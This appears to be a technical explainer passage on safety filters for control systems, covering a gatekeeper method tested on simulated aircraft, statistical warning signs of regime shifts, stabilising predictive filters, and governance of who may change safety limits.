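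For example, the car is 40 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and can brake at 6 m/s². Its plan is to keep driving, and its backup is to brake fully. Driving on for 0.3 seconds and then braking uses 39.3 metres, so the gatekeeper accepts that candidate. After 0.3 seconds, 34 metres remain. Driving on for another 0.1 seconds before braking would use 35.3 metres, so the gatekeeper rejects that candidate. The car follows the accepted candidate and brakes.

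The gatekeeper only has to check each candidate trajectory until it reaches the backup set, because the backup controller keeps the system safe from then on. So if the system starts with a safe committed trajectory, it always has one.

Agrawal and Panagou tested the method on three simulated aircraft flying in formation among 24 zones they had to avoid. The aircraft couldn't stop, because their minimum speed was 80% of their maximum. The followers' backup was to join the leader's path, which a planner had already made safe.

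| Method | Entered a forbidden zone | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | No | 3.61 |
| Filter based on control barrier functions | Yes | 9.49 |
| Repeated trajectory optimisation | Yes | 302.65 |

Planning the leader's path beforehand took about 13 seconds, so the gatekeeper's 3.61 seconds can't include that time. The barrier functions may also have been invalid under the aircraft's speed and turning limits, so the comparison doesn't show how a properly constructed barrier filter would perform. The test covered one scenario and did not account for collisions between the aircraft.

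The gatekeeper's guarantee also relies on its map of safe states. If a new obstacle appears on the committed path, the path is no longer safe, and the system may not have another safe one.

### Signs of an approaching regime shift

Forecasting requires a model of how the system will behave, which engineers often lack for a city or an institution. Basir wants auditors to track "reachability pressure", which he describes as closeness to forbidden conditions under continued operation. He suggests watching how fast tokens accumulate and how often critical events occur, but gives no formula or scale.

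One possible measure is the smallest number of events that could lead to a forbidden marking. In the oversight net from the previous section, this number is nine at the start, three after the second staff cut, and one after two more good intervals. However, this measure counts routine and very rare events equally, and its accuracy depends on how well the net models the system.

Another approach looks for a change in how the system recovers from small disturbances. Near some tipping thresholds, recovery slows down. As a toy model, let x be the difference between a queue and its usual length, with

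x(next) = φx + noise.

Here φ is the share of a deviation that remains after one step. If the noise is independent from step to step, the variance V of x settles at the value that satisfies V = φ²V + noise variance, which is the noise variance divided by 1 − φ². The *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one value and the next, equals φ. At φ = 1 the queue no longer tends to return to its usual length.

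| φ (autocorrelation) | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | Share of a disturbance left after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 59% |

A monitor could therefore warn of a shift if both variance and autocorrelation rise. Variance alone can mislead. If the typical size of the noise doubles while φ stays at 0.5, variance rises to 5.33 times the original noise variance, but the system recovers as fast as before.

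False alarms also arise by chance. Suppose the monitor estimates φ from a window of 50 readings and raises an alarm if the estimate is above 0.7. By a rough calculation, about 3% of windows would trigger an alarm when the true φ is 0.5. With one separate window a day, the monitor would raise about 11 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would remove nearly all of them, but the monitor would then miss between a tenth and a fifth of the windows in which φ had reached 0.9.

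Judging these signals by past collapses can make them look more reliable than they are. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that shifted purely by chance. When they selected the runs that ended in a shift, common warning signals gave more false positives than usual.

Some shifts happen without such warning. When a line failed in the toy transformer model, k jumped from 0.48 to 0.6, with no gradual approach to detect. By contrast, as the adaptive controller's estimate drifts from 1 to 0.6, the factor that multiplies each error goes from 0 to −0.67. Variance rises, but autocorrelation becomes negative, so a monitor that only checks whether autocorrelation is approaching +1 would miss the danger. The city's signal controller that never retries plan B may show no change in variance or autocorrelation.

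False-alarm and miss rates depend on the noise, the number of readings and the speed of the change, so a rate measured on one system may not apply to another. These signals are probably better used to prompt a closer inspection, with a tested filter or backup to prevent harm.

### When the filter keeps intervening

A safety filter that intervenes repeatedly can cause harm even when each intervention is locally stabilising, much as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Even with correct sensors, a filter could keep pushing a car back from the edge of its lane while the driver keeps steering towards it. The car would never leave the lane, but it could weave along the edge indefinitely.

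An ordinary predictive filter plans several steps ahead to a safe final set. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) confirm that such a filter guarantees that the system obeys its constraints, but not that it settles.

Their remedy is a second limit on the filter's plan. They assign the plan a cost, which is mainly the sum of its predicted deviations from a target, and require this cost to fall at every step:

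next cost ≤ present cost − ζ × cost of the current step.

For example, if the present plan has a cost of 100, the current step accounts for 20 of that, and ζ is 0.1, the next plan can have a cost of at most 98. A smaller ζ gives the controller more freedom. If the designer requires too large a decrease, the filter might find no plan that qualifies.

The cost can't go below zero, so it can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever. The deviations must therefore shrink towards zero, whatever the controller proposes. The filter would have to bring the weaving car gradually back to its intended path.

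This answers the objection for one system with an adequate model and a target it can hold. It doesn't cover two junctions with separate filters unless the model includes how each affects the other.

A stabilising filter can also hide a deteriorating controller, because operators see no violations. They could count the filter's interventions and investigate if, say, there are more than five in an hour. Engineers should calibrate any predictive monitor on runs with the filter switched on, because the filter changes how the system behaves.

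### Who may change the limits

Basir makes governance responsible for deciding when to change a deadline, an alarm threshold or a filter's safe set. Governance determines who may change the system, under what conditions and by what procedure. A learning controller may optimise within the limits but may not change them. For instance, a city could let its traffic department run the controller but require a board that includes the ambulance service to approve changes to the 60-second rule.

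Basir doesn't explain how the board should test a change, but the board could adapt a procedure from the technical methods. Before deploying a new policy, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate how far it could alter other people's behaviour, and they recalibrate on new runs afterwards. The board could also follow the gatekeeper's rule and keep the last accepted limits in force until the new ones pass every check.

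One of those checks must cover the system's state at the moment of the change. Suppose engineers lower the assumed braking rate from 6 to 4 m/s² while a car is 40 metres from the wall and travelling towards it at 20 m/s. The new rule requires 50 metres at that speed, so no action can satisfy it. They should make the change while the car is stationary or far enough from the wall.

The board also needs to compare each change with both the original and the latest limits. If it judged each proposal only against the current deadline, it could approve six five-second extensions and turn a 60-second deadline into a 90-second one. A cap on the total extension, such as 10 seconds unless there is a new public review, would prevent this.
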